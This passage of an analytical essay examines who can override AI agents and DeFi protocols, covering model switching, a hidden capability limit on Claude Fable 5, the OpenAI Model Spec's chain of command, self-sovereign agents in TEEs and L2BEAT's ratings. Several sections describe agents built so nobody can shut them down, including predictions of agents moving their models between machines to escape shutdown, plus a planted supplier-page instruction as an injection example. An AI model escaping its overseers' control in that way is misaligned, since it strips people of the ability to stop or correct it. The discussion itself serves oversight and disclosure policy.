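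The Decoder reports that OpenAI first presented the idea as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and that Turley's description covered a much wider range of conversations. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found no way to turn the system off and quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides". In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber objected to paying for GPT-4o, an older model, without being able to keep a chat on it.

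OpenAI had a reasonable case for sending a person in crisis to a model designed to handle the conversation with more care, but that doesn't explain why users had to ask which model was answering. A small label naming the model would have left the safeguard in place, though it might have felt cold to someone in distress.

Anthropic used such a label when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. It said that users would always be told when this happened and that the safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions, though it admitted they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

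A purchasing agent could trigger these checks even if its user never asked for anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. A supplier's page about rat poison might conceivably trigger one. When the model is switched in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

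The bakery's agent would probably reach Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Switching is off there until the customer sets it up. The software receives a code indicating that the model has stopped, and the software maker is responsible for handling that code or passing it on. If the maker has done neither, the manager may not learn of the block until the flour doesn't arrive.

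### A limit that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden limit. According to its system card, a 319-page safety document, Anthropic would make Claude less effective on requests to develop advanced AI models, such as requests to design AI chips or systems for training models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users would still get an answer, but with no sign that Anthropic had weakened it.

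*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected its hidden limit on the model to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours of the launch. Anthropic soon agreed to make the limit visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

One argument for secrecy is that a visible block would have prompted the people most willing to break Anthropic's terms to rephrase the request or use another model. But an honest user caught by mistake could waste days on a poor answer without knowing there was anything to appeal. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while holding back others who tried to do the same, so the limit also protected its competitive position.

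Anthropic had disclosed the limit on Fable 5 in the system card, where few of its customers would look. Optimism's multisig was similarly hard to find out about in 2023. However, an Optimism user who found the document could see on the blockchain when the signers replaced a contract, while a Fable 5 user could not have identified a weakened answer even after reading the system card.

Software makers can also change an agent without announcing it. Goldman recalls complaints earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had done this to Claude Code, its coding agent, and made it worse. Anthropic is both the provider and the software maker for Claude Code. When these are separate companies, a customer whose agent gets worse may not know which one to ask.

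### Suspension by government order

A US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on June 12 and cited national security. It required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

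The order covered only some users, but the override affected every user, evidently because Anthropic had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, and officials seemed worried about a technique for getting around the model's safeguards. The company said the technique it had reviewed revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had other evidence. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

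The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. An agent that could use only Fable 5 would have been unable to work for almost three weeks. One that could switch to another Claude model would have kept working, perhaps less well, because the order left those models available.

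### Whose instructions come first

The people in the bakery example may also give the agent conflicting instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, sets out how to handle such conflicts. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found its order of authority, the "chain of command", "fundamentally unchanged". The levels below follow OpenAI's (2025) fuller explanation in an earlier version and are illustrated with the bakery example.

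| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Don't help with illegal purchases |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a message it inserts | Apply stricter rules for younger users |
| Developer | The business using OpenAI's API | Buy only from approved suppliers |
| User | The person giving the agent a task | Order 20 bags of flour by Friday |
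| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can change | Keep explanations short |
| No authority | Web pages, files and results from tools | A supplier's page that reads "order 500 bags" |

When instructions conflict, those from a higher level override those from a lower one, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. In this example the software company is the "developer", so its instructions outrank the manager's. The bakery's settings also outrank the manager's instructions if the software includes them with the software company's instructions, but the manager can cancel them if the software sends them as a user message.

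Some of the chain is hidden from people lower down. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 text that developers may not know it has inserted a system message, and that users may not know about messages from OpenAI or the developer. OpenAI promised more transparency when it significantly changes how models behave in its consumer products.

The 2026 revision added a section on oversight. Under it, according to Mowshowitz, models should support attempts to correct them or shut them down, report signs that someone has compromised their oversight, and not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. Another change moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets that change. For the bakery, a side effect might be a monthly subscription that the agent starts to get a discount.

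OpenAI says models should follow the chain of command instead of working out for themselves what would benefit humanity. If they obeyed only the instructions that fit OpenAI's view of the good, it argues, the company would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. The chain of command limits that problem, but OpenAI still writes its top two levels.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets a looser order of trust. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users, but users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. For instance, an operator may restrict Claude to approved suppliers but may not turn it against the user's basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why.

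Claude may refuse a seriously unethical request, even from Anthropic. If Anthropic really wants to halt Claude, however, Claude can object but should not resist. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules of action. Rules make it easier for a deployer to predict who will win a conflict, but good judgment may work better in unforeseen cases.

Neither document guarantees that a model will follow it. A smart contract rejects every call from the wrong key, but a model only tends to follow instructions the way its provider trained it to. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Suspending an account or canceling the agent's card doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

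### What companies disclose about stop controls

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 kinds of information about each agent, including emergency stops. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. An entry for a stop control therefore means that the company describes one, but it may not work in the middle of a task.

The index lacks information for 227 of its 1,350 entries, or 17%. Gaps were much more common in the safety entries, where 135 of 240 had no public information. Only four of the 30 agents had public safety evaluations of the agent itself. Stop controls belong to a separate category, autonomy and control, which was not one of the two with the most gaps. Companies may be better at telling customers how to control an agent than at publishing evidence that it is safe.

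The index covers agents available by the end of 2025, so newer products may differ. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. Some useful documents may not have been public.

A working stop button can prevent the agent's next purchase, but an order that has already reached the supplier will go ahead unless somebody cancels it. The bakery would be safer if it could also block the agent's card without going through the agent's software. The bakery also can't learn from a description of the button which other companies can stop the agent.

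### Agents that hold their own keys

Some developers want an agent that nobody, including themselves, can overrule. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes "self-sovereign" agents that combine a language model with smart contracts and own the private keys to their wallets. As in DeFi, the appeal is that users don't have to trust the creator.

A program on an ordinary server can't reliably keep a key secret from whoever controls the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that is meant to solve this problem. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains that even the machine's operating system can't read the memory inside it. A creator can use a TEE to give up access to the agent's wallet:

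1. The creator publishes the agent's code and loads it into the TEE, where the processor records a digital fingerprint of the code.
2. The code generates the wallet's private key inside the sealed memory, so the creator never sees it.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint. Outsiders check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the published code, a procedure called remote attestation.
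4. The agent signs its payments inside the TEE and stores the key outside only in encrypted form.

Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. If the code includes a function that sends the key to the creator, the processor will still sign the attestation. Someone has to read the code to find such a function, and most customers can't.

Updates pose the same dilemma for an AI agent as for an upgradeable contract. A creator who can install new code that can access the old key can still empty the agent's wallet. The creator could let a multisig or a DAO approve updates, but then its members would hold the override.

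The owner of the machine can also turn it off. A TEE protects the agent's secrets from the host but can't force the host to keep running the agent. Several hosts could each run a copy of the agent if its designers find a safe way to share the key among the copies.

If the agent sends its questions to a model on a provider's servers, the TEE protects the wallet but not the answers. The provider can replace the model, filter requests or close the account, as it could with the bakery's agent. Running an open model inside the TEE would avoid this, though the agent would usually be less capable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* points to research that extends TEE protection to the specialized processors that large models need.

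The agent must also pay its bills. If it has US$6,000 and spends US$40 a day more than it earns, it will run out of money in 150 days. If its design allows changes, anyone who then supplies more money can ask for them in return. The creator may also have influenced how the agent behaves from the start by choosing its goal, as Moltbook's users could.

Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that such agents inherit "non-overrideability" from the infrastructure they run on. But the agents are also subject to any override powers in the network and tokens they use. Even if the TEE fully protects the key, Circle could still freeze the agent's USDC, and Arbitrum's security council could move its ether.

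Fully independent agents still seem to be rare. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sorts blockchain agents into assistive ones that give advice, semi-autonomous ones that spend within set limits, and fully autonomous ones that manage their own funds and sign without human approval. The least developed areas it lists include self-sustaining agents, which pay their operating costs from their own income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats agents that can support and extend themselves as an emerging prospect that still faces technical barriers.

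The newsletter Hyperdimensional predicts that future agents will move their models between machines so that no one person can shut them down. That would weaken the host's power over them and, if the agents ran their own models, the model provider's power too. The agents would still have to buy computing power, and any supplier that recognized such an agent could refuse to sell to it.

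## What an honest disclosure of override power would contain

The bakery's manager could read every contract and policy behind the purchasing agent and still not learn who can overrule it. DeFi users have the same problem, although much of what they need is on a public ledger. The European Union's laws on crypto and AI cover parts of the subject, and a bill in the US Congress would cover a little more. None of them would give the manager or DeFi users a plain list of who holds which powers.

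### What the law already requires

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied in full since December 30, 2024. Anyone offering a token to the public in the EU usually has to publish a white paper describing the token, its technology and its risks. The white paper must set out the conditions for changing holders' rights, which arguably include an issuer's power to freeze tokens. But issuers don't have to reveal who holds the keys, how many keyholders must sign, or how often they have used the power.

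MiCA also leaves out services that companies provide "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". The phrase comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, and MiCA never defines it. Oasis would have had trouble claiming the exemption, since its signers could seize a customer's vault. A network with an elected council is harder to classify. Any project seeking the exemption has a reason to play down its powers, because a frank description of a freeze function is good evidence that the project doesn't qualify.

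In the United States, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) would also make much of a system's legal treatment depend on who controls it. Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on a legislation-tracking site, describes a certificate for "mature blockchain systems" that would move a token from the securities regulator to the CFTC. In the version the House passed in July 2025, a system is mature if no person, or group under common control, controls it. A related part of the bill, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, aims to exempt developers from money transmitter rules if they can't move users' assets on their own. Each member of a council that needs nine signatures could argue that they meet this condition, even though nine members together can move any of the assets.

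These tests would settle which regulator is in charge and who needs a license. The House version would also make token issuers explain how people can change the system. That is closer to what users need, but it wouldn't produce a record of how anyone has used an override.

The CLARITY Act is stalled in any case. Ng (2026), in *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*, reports that Senate Republicans released a 635-page revision on September 13, with changes to the part on developers. Two days later, a motion to end debate on taking up the bill failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). Senators have not voted on the bill itself, and in mid-November Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, was still asking whether they would before January.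 If they don't, the bill lapses and its supporters must start again.

The EU's AI Act has three relevant articles. It calls the company that puts a finished system on the market the "provider". For the bakery's agent, that would probably be the small software company, so the table uses "maker" instead.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The maker of a high-risk system gives deployers instructions that cover human oversight, planned changes and software updates | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
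| 14 | The maker designs a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely | The same dates |
| 50 | The maker ensures that people who deal directly with an AI system know it is one, unless that is obvious | August 2, 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. Article 14 is the closest of the three to a right of override, and Article 13 requires instructions on how to use it. But both concern the deployer's own power to stop the system, not other companies' powers over the deployer.

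A program that buys flour is almost certainly not a high-risk use, a category that includes hiring and credit scoring. A supplier's sales clerk may have a right under Article 50 to know that the customer is a program, but the baker has no right under these articles to know who can change that program.

### L2BEAT's stages

Volunteers and researchers at L2BEAT, not a regulator, produce the most developed public rating of override powers. Since June 2023 they have graded rollups, which are networks, such as Arbitrum, that process transactions themselves and post records of them on Ethereum. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework* (2025) describes Stage 0 as control by a few parties, Stage 2 as control by code, and Stage 1 as something in between.

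The table combines the rules in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* with a change L2BEAT announced in its April 2026 *Stage 1 update*. The challenge period applies to "optimistic" rollups, which accept a record as true unless someone proves it false during that period.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security council | No requirement | At least eight members from varied organizations, with public names or pseudonyms; 75% must sign | May act only on errors that the contracts can detect |
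| Notice of the council's upgrades | None | None | 30 days, except to fix such errors |
| Notice of anyone else's upgrades | None | An exit window of at least 7 days | An exit window of at least 30 days, even after a DAO vote |
| Challenge period | No minimum | At least 5 days | At least 7 days |
| Who can challenge a false record | At least five outsiders | Enough people that only 75% of the council could let a false one through | Anyone |

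One example of an error that contracts can detect is two mathematical proofs that both pass the network's test but contradict each other. A theft from someone's bridge is not that kind of error, so a Stage 2 council could not have taken the Kelp ether.

A Stage 1 council can replace the code without notice, so the label doesn't guarantee that users can leave before a change. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 129 projects of all grades in L2BEAT's data, 86% allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. In about half of the projects, withdrawals could freeze if the operator who submits the network's records to Ethereum stopped working.

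They also collected 32 public incidents from June 2022 to August 2025. Most were outages, with 59% involving disruptions to the sequencer. Few users therefore seem to have lost money through a hostile rollup upgrade, but Ishmaev and colleagues warn that such a power can be absent from the incident record until somebody abuses it.

L2BEAT acknowledges a larger omission, that its stages measure decentralization and not security. A team could launch a badly tested network with no council and earn Stage 2. Suppose a network has a 5% chance each year of a serious bug, its council would stop half of such bugs in time, and there is a 1% chance each year that a thief deceives the council or takes it over. The yearly risk is about 3.5% with the council and 5% without it. If better testing cuts the chance of a bug to 1%, the council raises the risk from 1% to 1.5%. The risk is the same with or without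 the council when the chance of a bug is 2%.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real network, and the network's stage gives no information about them. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, therefore wants sites like L2BEAT to show a network's stage together with how mature its proof system is and who has audited that system.

Projects also learn to meet a rating's formal requirements without fulfilling their purpose. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* gives the example of Starknet, where one company normally produces the proofs that withdrawals depend on. If the company stops, any three of the twelve council members can take over, so in theory withdrawals fail only if ten members refuse to help. But producing the proofs takes a lot of equipment, and nobody had specified how users blocked by the company should contact the council.

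L2BEAT proposed a "walkaway test" that would require Stage 1 networks to keep working safely if the council disappears. Starknet's reply on its forum, *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, argued that this requirement belonged in Stage 2 and that a new Stage 3 should cover protection from a malicious council. Starknet would presumably have lost its Stage 1 rating under the test. Its objection was still reasonable, because a rating that keeps changing is hard to build for. L2BEAT now lists Arbitrum as passing the test.

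L2BEAT has to make judgment calls too, such as deciding case by case whether a council is diverse enough. It let Arbitrum stay at Stage 1 with a challenge period of 6 days and 8 hours, below the 7-day minimum, while discussing a lower minimum. The period was short because Arbitrum's developers had assumed slower Ethereum blocks. Bartek Kiepuszewski of L2BEAT also sits on Arbitrum's security council. His experience rating councils makes him well qualified to serve on one, but readers of the rating should know that he does.

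### Eight questions for the holder of an override

A stage combines many powers into one grade, but a user who wants to know what might happen to their money needs more detail. The first two questions, about scope and authority, come from Elem and Talmon's grid. Drift's customers could have answered both and still not known how easily a stranger could deceive the signers. The other questions come from similar gaps in the cases discussed so far.

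1. What can the holder change, stop or reverse? The answer should include powers that nobody has switched on. Since August 2026, L2BEAT has tracked a function in Arbitrum's software that lets an approved "filterer" make chosen transactions fail. Arbitrum has appointed no filterers, but the function is active on Robinhood Chain.
2. Who holds each power, and how many must agree? One body can have several thresholds. Buterin, for instance, suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by a week or two, so that the others have time to act.
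3. How independent are the holders? Multichain's customers needed to know about a shared cloud account. Employers, devices and sources of information matter as well.
4. How fast can the holders act, and what notice do users get? This should give the time left for a user to decide after subtracting the time it takes to withdraw.
5. Under what conditions may they act? The name service ENS has a council whose mandate is to cancel malicious proposals, and ENS DAO publishes examples, such as a proposal that violates its constitution.
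6. When have they used the power before? The list should include mistakes and routine uses, which a history of famous rescues leaves out.
7. What can an affected user do? Justin Sun could not sell his tokens, vote with them or get an early ruling on the freeze. A disclosure should cover leaving, appealing and compensation.
8. Who can compel the holder to act, and when does the power end? A court order compelled Oasis. At ENS, ENS DAO explains, anyone can remove the council's power after two years.

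The end date at ENS protects against stolen keys as well as inertia. Four of the council's eight members can cancel a proposal, so a thief with four keys could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council. The DAO would be stuck until the council's power expired, which would take two years at most.

Ishmaev and colleagues would go further and write the conditions into the contracts, so that a council could act only after a fault that anyone can verify. That works for contradictory proofs, but it would have prevented Arbitrum's council from seizing stolen ether, because a contract can't distinguish a thief from a customer. Projects that want the power to recover stolen money have to state its conditions in words and accept that people will argue about them.

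### The Arbitrum council's answers

Arbitrum already publishes much of this. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* lists the council's members, threshold and delays, and Arbitrum DAO explains in its documentation how members can lose their seats. The table combines that material with the council's own posts in the form of a disclosure.

| Question | Arbitrum's security council |
|---|---|
| What can it change, stop or reverse? | All the core contracts, and through them any user's balance on the network. It can't reach funds that have already moved to Ethereum. |
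| Who holds the power? | Twelve elected members, nine of whom must sign. |
| How independent are they? | Eight individuals and four security or risk firms, with a limit of three members per organization. Nothing published on shared devices or on how each member checks a transaction. |
| How fast, and with what notice? | At once and without notice in an emergency. About 17.4 days for ordinary changes, 10 of them usable. |
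| Under what conditions? | "A true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability. No published rule on stolen funds. |
| Past uses? | Six known emergency actions since September 2024, two of which took stolen assets. |
| What can a user do? | Leave before an ordinary change but not before an emergency one. Ask the DAO to return funds, or go to court. No compensation scheme in the notice of the first seizure. |
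| Who can compel it, and when does the power end? | Courts that can reach its members or the companies around it. The DAO may limit or abolish the council, but has set no end date. |

L2BEAT gives the exit window for ordinary changes as both 17.4 days and 10 days. An approved change waits 8 days on Arbitrum, spends about 6.4 days in transit to Ethereum and waits another 3 days there, so it takes effect after 17.4 days. A user's withdrawal takes the same 6.4 days in transit, plus up to a day if the network's operator ignores the request, which leaves 10 days to notice the change and decide whether to leave. A disclosure that gave only the 17.4-day figure would be accurate, but a user who relied on it and waited until day 12 to withdraw would be too late.

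The council's members include well-known investigators and engineers, and the firms Gauntlet, Immunefi, Certora and OpenZeppelin compete for some of the same work, which suggests that the members are independent of one another. But they all rely on contributors to Arbitrum, who prepare each transaction before the council verifies it. If someone corrupted a transaction before it reached the members, the council's safety would depend on how many of them checked it with their own tools. The thieves who robbed Radiant and Bybit exploited this verification step. The council could publish its checking procedure without naming anyone's devices.

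A firm can also serve on several councils. The Arbitrum Foundation notes that Gauntlet also sits on Scroll's and Polygon's councils. This is a sign of experience, but a thief who broke into Gauntlet might get a council key for each of the three networks. Someone who read only one network's L2BEAT entry wouldn't learn of this overlap.

The rules let token holders remove a council member if at least 10% of votable tokens take part and five-sixths of the votes favor removal. However, L2BEAT says the DAO cannot override the council. Nine members who wanted to keep their power could cancel the DAO's decisions during the 17.4 days, or replace the contracts that carry them out. Nothing suggests that the present members would try, but a disclosure should still say whether token holders could override a council that refused to cooperate.

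The conditions for using the power are the hardest part of the disclosure to write. Arbitrum DAO's documentation doesn't make clear when the council may take stolen funds, and commenters were asking for clearer rules even before the second seizure. Two seizures are enough for a disclosure to describe the council's practice, such as how large a theft must be, what evidence the council wants and whether the police must confirm the theft.

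Someone whose funds the council had taken by mistake would find it hard to appeal. Submitting a binding proposal to the DAO requires a million ARB in delegated votes, so most people would have to persuade a large delegate to sponsor them. Binance could do that, but a smaller user would need an easier route, such as a hearing before council members who had not signed the seizure.

### The purchasing agent's answers

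The software maker and the model's provider would both have to contribute to the disclosure for the bakery's agent. The software maker deals with the bakery and can describe its own powers, but it doesn't know how the provider makes decisions. The provider does, but its customer is the software maker, and it may never have heard of the bakery. The specifics in the middle column are invented, and the right-hand column lists what the provider would have to add.

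| Question | What the software maker could write | What the provider would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| What can it change, stop or reverse? | We can change the agent's instructions and tools, or cancel the service. We can't recall an order. | Whether it can replace the model, add hidden instructions, weaken answers or suspend the account |
| Who holds the power? | Any two of our four engineers can approve an update. | Which teams can change a live model or its instructions, and how many people must approve |
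| How independent are they? | All four work in one office. Our main and spare models come from different providers but run on one cloud host. | Whether the approver can be the author's own manager, and which other companies it depends on |
| How fast, and with what notice? | We give a day's notice of updates, except urgent repairs. | How much notice it gives before retiring a model, and which changes come without any |
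| Under what conditions? | Security repairs, unpaid bills, or a provider's new terms. | Its rules on misuse, and its policy on government orders |
| Past uses? | One urgent repair and three outages this year. | Every block, switch of model and suspension that affected this account |
| What can a user do? | Switch to the spare model or order by phone. We refund fees, but not lost sales. | Whether the bakery can appeal directly or only through us |
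| Who can compel it, and when does the power end? | Courts where we are based. Our access ends when you cancel and change your passwords. | Which governments can give it orders, and whether it may tell customers about them |

A manager could read the middle column in two minutes and use it to make useful decisions, such as keeping enough flour for a week or putting the spare model on another host. The right-hand column matters more to a business that relies heavily on agents, because the provider's powers affect so many customers at once.

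Each company could have a duty to disclose override powers to its direct customer, and the last company in the chain would combine the answers. Food labels work roughly this way. A bakery can list the allergens in its bread because the mill told it what was in the flour. A software maker could not then leave an answer blank and blame its provider. It could write "our provider won't tell us", but some customers would choose a competitor with a better answer.

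Some answers will have to be general. A provider may be under a secret court order, or may not want to reveal which pattern of requests triggers a filter. It can still disclose that secret orders are possible, that the filter exists, and what happens to a blocked request. Disclosing that much would probably have prevented most of the complaints about Claude Fable 5's hidden limit.

### Reading a contract and trusting a provider

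Anyone can check much of the Arbitrum table, and the work is getting easier. After the Drift theft, a friend of Nick Hill's could no longer see a deposit at Project 0, a lending program that had put customers' money into Drift. Hill spent five hours searching the blockchain's records for it with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. As Hill (2026) recounts in *Who Controls Your DeFi Deposits?*, he then used the same agent to audit the admin powers at six large lending programs. The audit took one person about 20 hours over three days.

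The agent read the programs' code and built tools to query the live blockchain. Hill scored each program on ten measures, including who can change the rules, how long users have to react and whether anything limits what an administrator can do to a balance. The two programs on Ethereum had timelocks of one to two days and a committee that could cancel a suspicious change. None of the programs on Solana had either, although Solana's developers have the tools to build them.

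Project 0 had announced losses of about US$1.9 million, spread over depositors as cuts of 1% to 6.62%. Hill found cuts of about that size, but also found that an administrator had completely erased the positions of 198 users. These users' deposits came to US$5.02 million, more than two and a half times the announced loss, and remained on Drift's books under Project 0's control. Hill found no public mention of them. Project 0's founder had promised to share any money recovered from Drift among users who had taken a percentage cut, which would exclude the 198.

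Project 0 may have an explanation, and Hill has published corrections to parts of the audit. But he also published the transaction signatures and a tool for reconstructing each user's deposit, so anyone can test the finding. Hill had publicly argued that Solana was undervalued, so he had no obvious motive to find fault with its programs.

An audit of this kind covers only what the code permits. Less than three weeks after the Drift theft, Aave, one of the programs with good safeguards, faced as much as US$230 million in bad debt because it had accepted Kelp's token as collateral. Hill points out that his index doesn't measure that risk. Code also can't show whether the signers are independent, so someone has to ask them.

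The bakery could not hire Hill to repeat the exercise on its agent, because a provider's hidden instructions, filters and access rules are on private computers. Customers can trust the provider's description of these controls, or the provider can give them evidence through an outside audit, a signed log or attestation.

An auditor with access to the provider's staff and systems could test whether one employee can change a live model alone, as someone apparently did with Grok's instructions. But the result would be out of date as soon as the provider changed its procedures, and the provider would usually be paying the auditor. The auditor's instructions should require a list of every override power, including any that work as intended, as the administrator's powers at Drift did.

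A signed log would cover the time between audits. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does:

1. Whenever somebody changes the model, its hidden instructions or a filter, the provider's software adds an entry with the time and the number of people who approved the change.
2. The software calculates a new fingerprint from that entry and the fingerprint before it. If eₖ is the new entry, the fingerprint is hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ), where H is the hash function.
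3. The provider signs the fingerprint and sends it to customers, who keep a copy.

If a provider later deleted or rewrote an entry, every fingerprint after it would change and no longer match the customers' copies. An entry can contain a fingerprint of the instructions instead of the instructions themselves. The manager could still see that the instructions changed on the night the agent began to favor one flour supplier, and would know what to ask about.

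The log proves that nobody has altered the list since the provider published it, but not that the list is complete. An employee who changed the live instructions without going through the logging software would leave no entry. Attestation could help by showing that the computers running the model use software that accepts only logged instructions. An unlogged change would then fail or be detected. Large providers would probably have to rebuild much of how they serve their models, and they would still need auditors to read the software. An audit and a log seem sufficient for an agent that buys flour, though an agent that manages a pension fund might justify the extra expense.

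### Thieves, indifferent users and lawsuits

Publishing a list of who holds which key helps thieves. The thieves who robbed Drift spent six months getting to know its contributors, and such a list might have shortened that by a few weeks. Named signers may also face threats at home.

Thresholds and delays are on the public ledger, though, so leaving them out of a disclosure gives little protection. Hill mapped the powers of six programs in 20 hours. A thief can do the same, and newer AI models have presumably made it faster. A project therefore loses little by publishing its powers, thresholds, delays and rules, but it has good reason to withhold signers' home addresses, device models and the times when they are available.

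Whether to withhold the holders' names is harder to decide, since outsiders need them to judge independence. L2BEAT accepts pseudonyms, and Arbitrum's council includes members who go by "fred" and "gzeon". An outside auditor could learn their real identities and publish only the conclusion, such as "twelve people, nine employers, no shared cloud accounts". Secrecy about an unrepaired flaw is also reasonable if a full account follows the repair, as it did after the council's September 2024 upgrade.

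Another objection is that nobody will read such a disclosure. In *Real State of L2s*, a talk on networks built on Ethereum, Kiepuszewski complained that many of them keep essential data on what might as well be a server in someone's basement, and said that maybe users don't care. He could be right, given that in July 2025 users had more than US$40 billion in the L2BEAT category that includes the least safe systems, according to Ishmaev and colleagues.

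But developers do read L2BEAT's ratings. A proposal on Tally to lengthen one of Arbitrum's timelocks from 3 to 8 days listed turning a red slice of L2BEAT's chart yellow as one of its benefits. Arbitrum also had a second multisig, for non-urgent changes, that needed only seven of twelve signatures. Another proposal on Tally described this as below L2BEAT's minimum for a security council, and the multisig now needs nine. Optimism's *Upgrade 16 Proposal* removed a privileged role partly to keep meeting L2BEAT's Stage 1 rules.

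These projects are among the most ambitious, and they gave other reasons too. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reports that when L2BEAT tightened its definitions in June 2025, only 26 of 136 listed projects kept their status as networks secured by Ethereum, and just eight had reached Stage 1. So a rating can lead the top projects to change while most others stay as they were. That still protects many people who have never heard of L2BEAT, since the top projects have many of the users. For AI agents, the readers would be insurers, large customers' purchasing departments and the software makers who choose a model.

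Liability is the most serious objection, because it is a reason for honest projects to say nothing. After the Kelp seizure, North Korea's creditors pursued Arbitrum DAO, and its voters worried about personal liability. They still approved the release with 91% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). A lawyer might well advise the next project not to publish a page headed "who can move your money".

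That advice would help less than it seems to. The creditors went after the DAO because the council had moved the ether, which everyone could see on the ledger. A court that wants to know who controls a contract can hire its own expert. A project that has told customers nobody can touch their funds may also face a claim for misleading them.

Projects have an incentive to hide override powers where the law rewards a lack of control, as MiCA's exemption does and the CLARITY Act would. A project that admits to a freeze function may need a license, while a rival with the same function and vaguer documents goes unnoticed for years. Voluntary disclosure will therefore come mostly from projects with little to hide. Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for disclosing these powers by providing that disclosure is not in itself an admission of liability. They could also make disclosure compulsory for anyone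 who can move or freeze more than a certain amount of other people's money, however the system is described. The threshold would be arbitrary, but regulators could check the contracts to see whether a project meets it, which they can't do with a standard like "fully decentralised".

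## Who should hold the override for AI agents

A complete disclosure would tell the bakery's manager who can overrule the purchasing agent, but not whether they are the right people to do so. That depends on what they can do. Someone may be able to stop an agent, change how it behaves, or take control of what it owns. These powers carry different risks and can have different holders.

### Stopping, changing and taking

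The power to stop an agent is usually the safest one to give to many people. If someone stops the bakery's agent by mistake, the manager can order flour by phone until it is running again. A mistaken stop matters much more if the agent manages a hospital's drug supply, so an agent like that needs a backup before anyone gets the power to stop it.

Changing an agent's behavior is more useful and easier to abuse. A provider can train a bad habit out of a model, but it could also add one, such as a slight preference for one supplier. Taking control of an agent's money rarely helps in the first few minutes, because a freeze limits the damage just as well. Taking control also decides who gets the money, so people with a claim to it should be able to argue their case first.

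Some DeFi projects already divide these powers or have proposals to do so. *Discussion*, a proposal on the forum of the staking service stake.link, argues that unpausing should be the privileged operation because a pause does little harm and can be reversed. It would let an automated monitor pause transfers at once but require a delayed DAO vote to resume them. A DAO proposal listed on Goverland would create an elected Emergency Stop Committee whose multisig could only halt the project. Curve's emergency committee, as Elem and Talmon describe it, can stop payments of new tokens but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals.

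Even if the three powers are divided on paper, a provider that can change an agent's instructions may have all of them in practice, because it can also tell the agent to do nothing or to send its money somewhere else. The bakery can prevent some of this by setting a spending cap at its bank, which no instruction to the agent can raise.

### Comparing the candidates

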